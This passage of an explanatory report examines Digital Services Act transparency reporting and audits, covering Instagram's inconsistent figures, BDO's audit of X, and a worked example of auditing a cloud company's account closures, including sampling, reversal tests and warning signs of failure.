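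- **Over time.** Removals for child nudity and physical abuse of children rose from about 22,600 to 133,200 between the second and third reports, while automatic removals in that category fell by 24%. Instagram did not explain the change.

Part of the gap in account closures may arise because Instagram's reports count "terminations", while the database counts "restrictions", which could include temporary ones. Still, a difference of more than five million accounts is too large to leave unexplained when someone may lose their photographs or income with each closure.

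An auditor should follow up on the jump in child nudity removals. Instagram may have found more abuse or moved posts from another category, or reviewers may have begun to remove family pictures like the rash photograph. The totals are consistent with all three explanations, so the auditor would need to check a sample of the removed posts to distinguish between them.

These studies describe a reporting system that was still changing. Sekwenz and colleagues covered the period before the common templates. Trujillo and colleagues report that by the second half of 2025, Instagram's two counts of own-initiative decisions were within about 5% of each other.

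### What the yearly audits found

Article 37 requires yearly audits of very large platforms. The auditor gives each obligation a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. In the first year, 18 of the 19 audits contained a negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The overall opinion is therefore not very informative, and readers have to look up the conclusion for the article that interests them.

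*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO's audit of X from August 2024 to June 2025, gives a negative overall opinion, but only because BDO reached no conclusion on ten provisions that the European Commission was investigating. These include the duties to handle notices of illegal content carefully and to tell the sender the outcome. Every provision on statements of reasons and internal complaints received at least "positive with comments".

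X also passed the audit of its duty to send its statements of reasons to the public database. Yet Trujillo and colleagues found that X has submitted only decisions about illegal content since the database opened, even though it took 20.9 million measures under its own terms in the second half of 2025. They gave X's database entries the lowest possible score for timeliness, consistency and completeness. Most of their data comes from after the audit period, but X was already leaving out decisions during that period. X may have passed because it was itself responsible for interpreting the obligations and developing the audit's benchmarks. If X and its auditor read the duty narrowly, X could pass even with most of its decisions missing.

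BDO tested only the design of X's procedures for 14 provisions under which X reported no cases, including those on out-of-court disputes. That is reasonable if there were no cases. An auditor could check by asking the certified dispute bodies whether they had sent X any cases.

The year before, X's auditor was FTI Consulting, which gave it negative conclusions on how it assessed and reduced risks, according to Albert (2025) in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. X did not follow FTI's recommendations and then hired BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions on matters under investigation, because the Commission may have evidence the auditors haven't seen. Albert objects that this removes the audit where it is most needed. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU rules require it to protect independence, so the change alone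 doesn't prove wrongdoing. But a platform that pays its auditor and can replace a critical one has a lot of influence over the result.

X's good marks for complaint handling were also unusual. KPMG, itself a DSA auditor, compared the second year's audits and found that the rules on content moderation drew the most negative conclusions, especially those on internal complaints, trusted flaggers and misuse. Users can't learn from X's marks or from this pattern how often appeals lead to the right answer. Albert notes that researchers have found it hard to tell from the published audits which methods and evidence the auditors used.

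Even the underlying documents can be hard to get. In September 2023 a journalist asked the European Commission for X's first risk assessment. The Commission refused, and later argued that it could presume such reports to be confidential without examining this one. X eventually published a redacted version. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) found maladministration because the Commission should have assessed this particular report and considered the public interest in checking very large platforms. The Commission had already rejected her recommendation to do so, and the decision closed the case without giving the journalist the redacted passages. As long as the Commission keeps withholding such reports, outsiders cannot challenge a platform's redactions.

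### An audit of the cloud company

The cloud company that closed the parent's account does not have to undergo a DSA audit for its private albums, because Article 37 covers only very large platforms and search engines. Suppose it commissions one anyway, for the 2,400 accounts it closed on child safety grounds between July and September 2026.

Before seeing any data, the auditor and the company write down which decisions they will examine, what counts as wrong and the highest acceptable error rate, here 3%. They also agree that the company can't end the contract or stop publication because it dislikes the result.

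The auditor first checks that the list of decisions is complete by comparing it with outside records, such as NCMEC's receipts. She then uses her own random numbers to pick 300 closures. The company doesn't learn which ones until it has handed over a sealed copy of the log, so staff can't alter the records first. She also draws 200 flags that reviewers dismissed, because closures alone wouldn't reveal abuse that a reviewer let through.

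A member of the auditor's team who has never worked with the company tries to reconstruct each decision from its record alone. An authorised employee answers his written questions about the sealed file.

Suppose an auditor samples 300 closures, can reconstruct the decisions behind 279 of them, and finds that six were wrong. The records for the other 21 are too incomplete to judge. If the auditor leaves those out, the error rate is 2.2%, and the company seems to pass. But the rate in the full sample could be from 2%, if all 21 decisions were right, to 9%, if all were wrong. The auditor should report both ends of this range and count the 21 records as a logging failure. Replacing them with better-documented cases would reward the company for keeping bad records.

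To test a reversal from end to end, the auditor opens two test accounts and uploads the same harmless picture of a teapot to both. A manager who knows about the test has the first picture confirmed as abuse, with a hidden mark that stops any report or hash from leaving the company. The software closes the first account, adds the picture's hash to its list and then closes the second account because its picture matches. The auditor appeals only for the first account, and the employee who handles the appeal doesn't know that it is a test.

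If the employee grants the appeal, the auditor checks every effect. For example, the first account might reopen within two hours with all its files, while the second stays closed and the teapot is still labelled as abuse in the training data. The reversal would then have failed, even though the person who appealed would be satisfied. A week later, the auditor uploads the picture again in case a backup has restored the hash. Because the test covers only the company's own systems, she also traces ten real reversals through to NCMEC's acknowledgements.

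The published report gives the sample sizes, intervals, unusable records and reversal times, with separate figures for each large language group. It also compares successful appeals with the 3% limit and states whether that check could have raised an alarm.

During the audit, certain signs should make the auditor look more closely, although none of them proves that a decision was wrong:

| Sign of failure | What may be behind it |
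|---|---|
| Staff offer to choose "typical" cases | The company knows which records are bad |
| Reversals that match no removal in the log | The log is incomplete, or the company has mixed different kinds of restoration |
| Fewer successful appeals, but no change to the classifier or the rules | Reviewers are refusing valid appeals |
| Exactly the same accuracy in every language | The company measured one language and copied the result |
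| Decisions within seconds of upload, labelled "not automated" | Staff or software fill in the field without checking |
| No known misses | Nobody has looked at unflagged files or followed up reports |
| Users receive no reference number, a problem that HateAid found on major platforms | People can't follow up their complaints, so the count of appeals is too low |
| The published total differs from the number of records | Two teams count different things, and nobody compares them |
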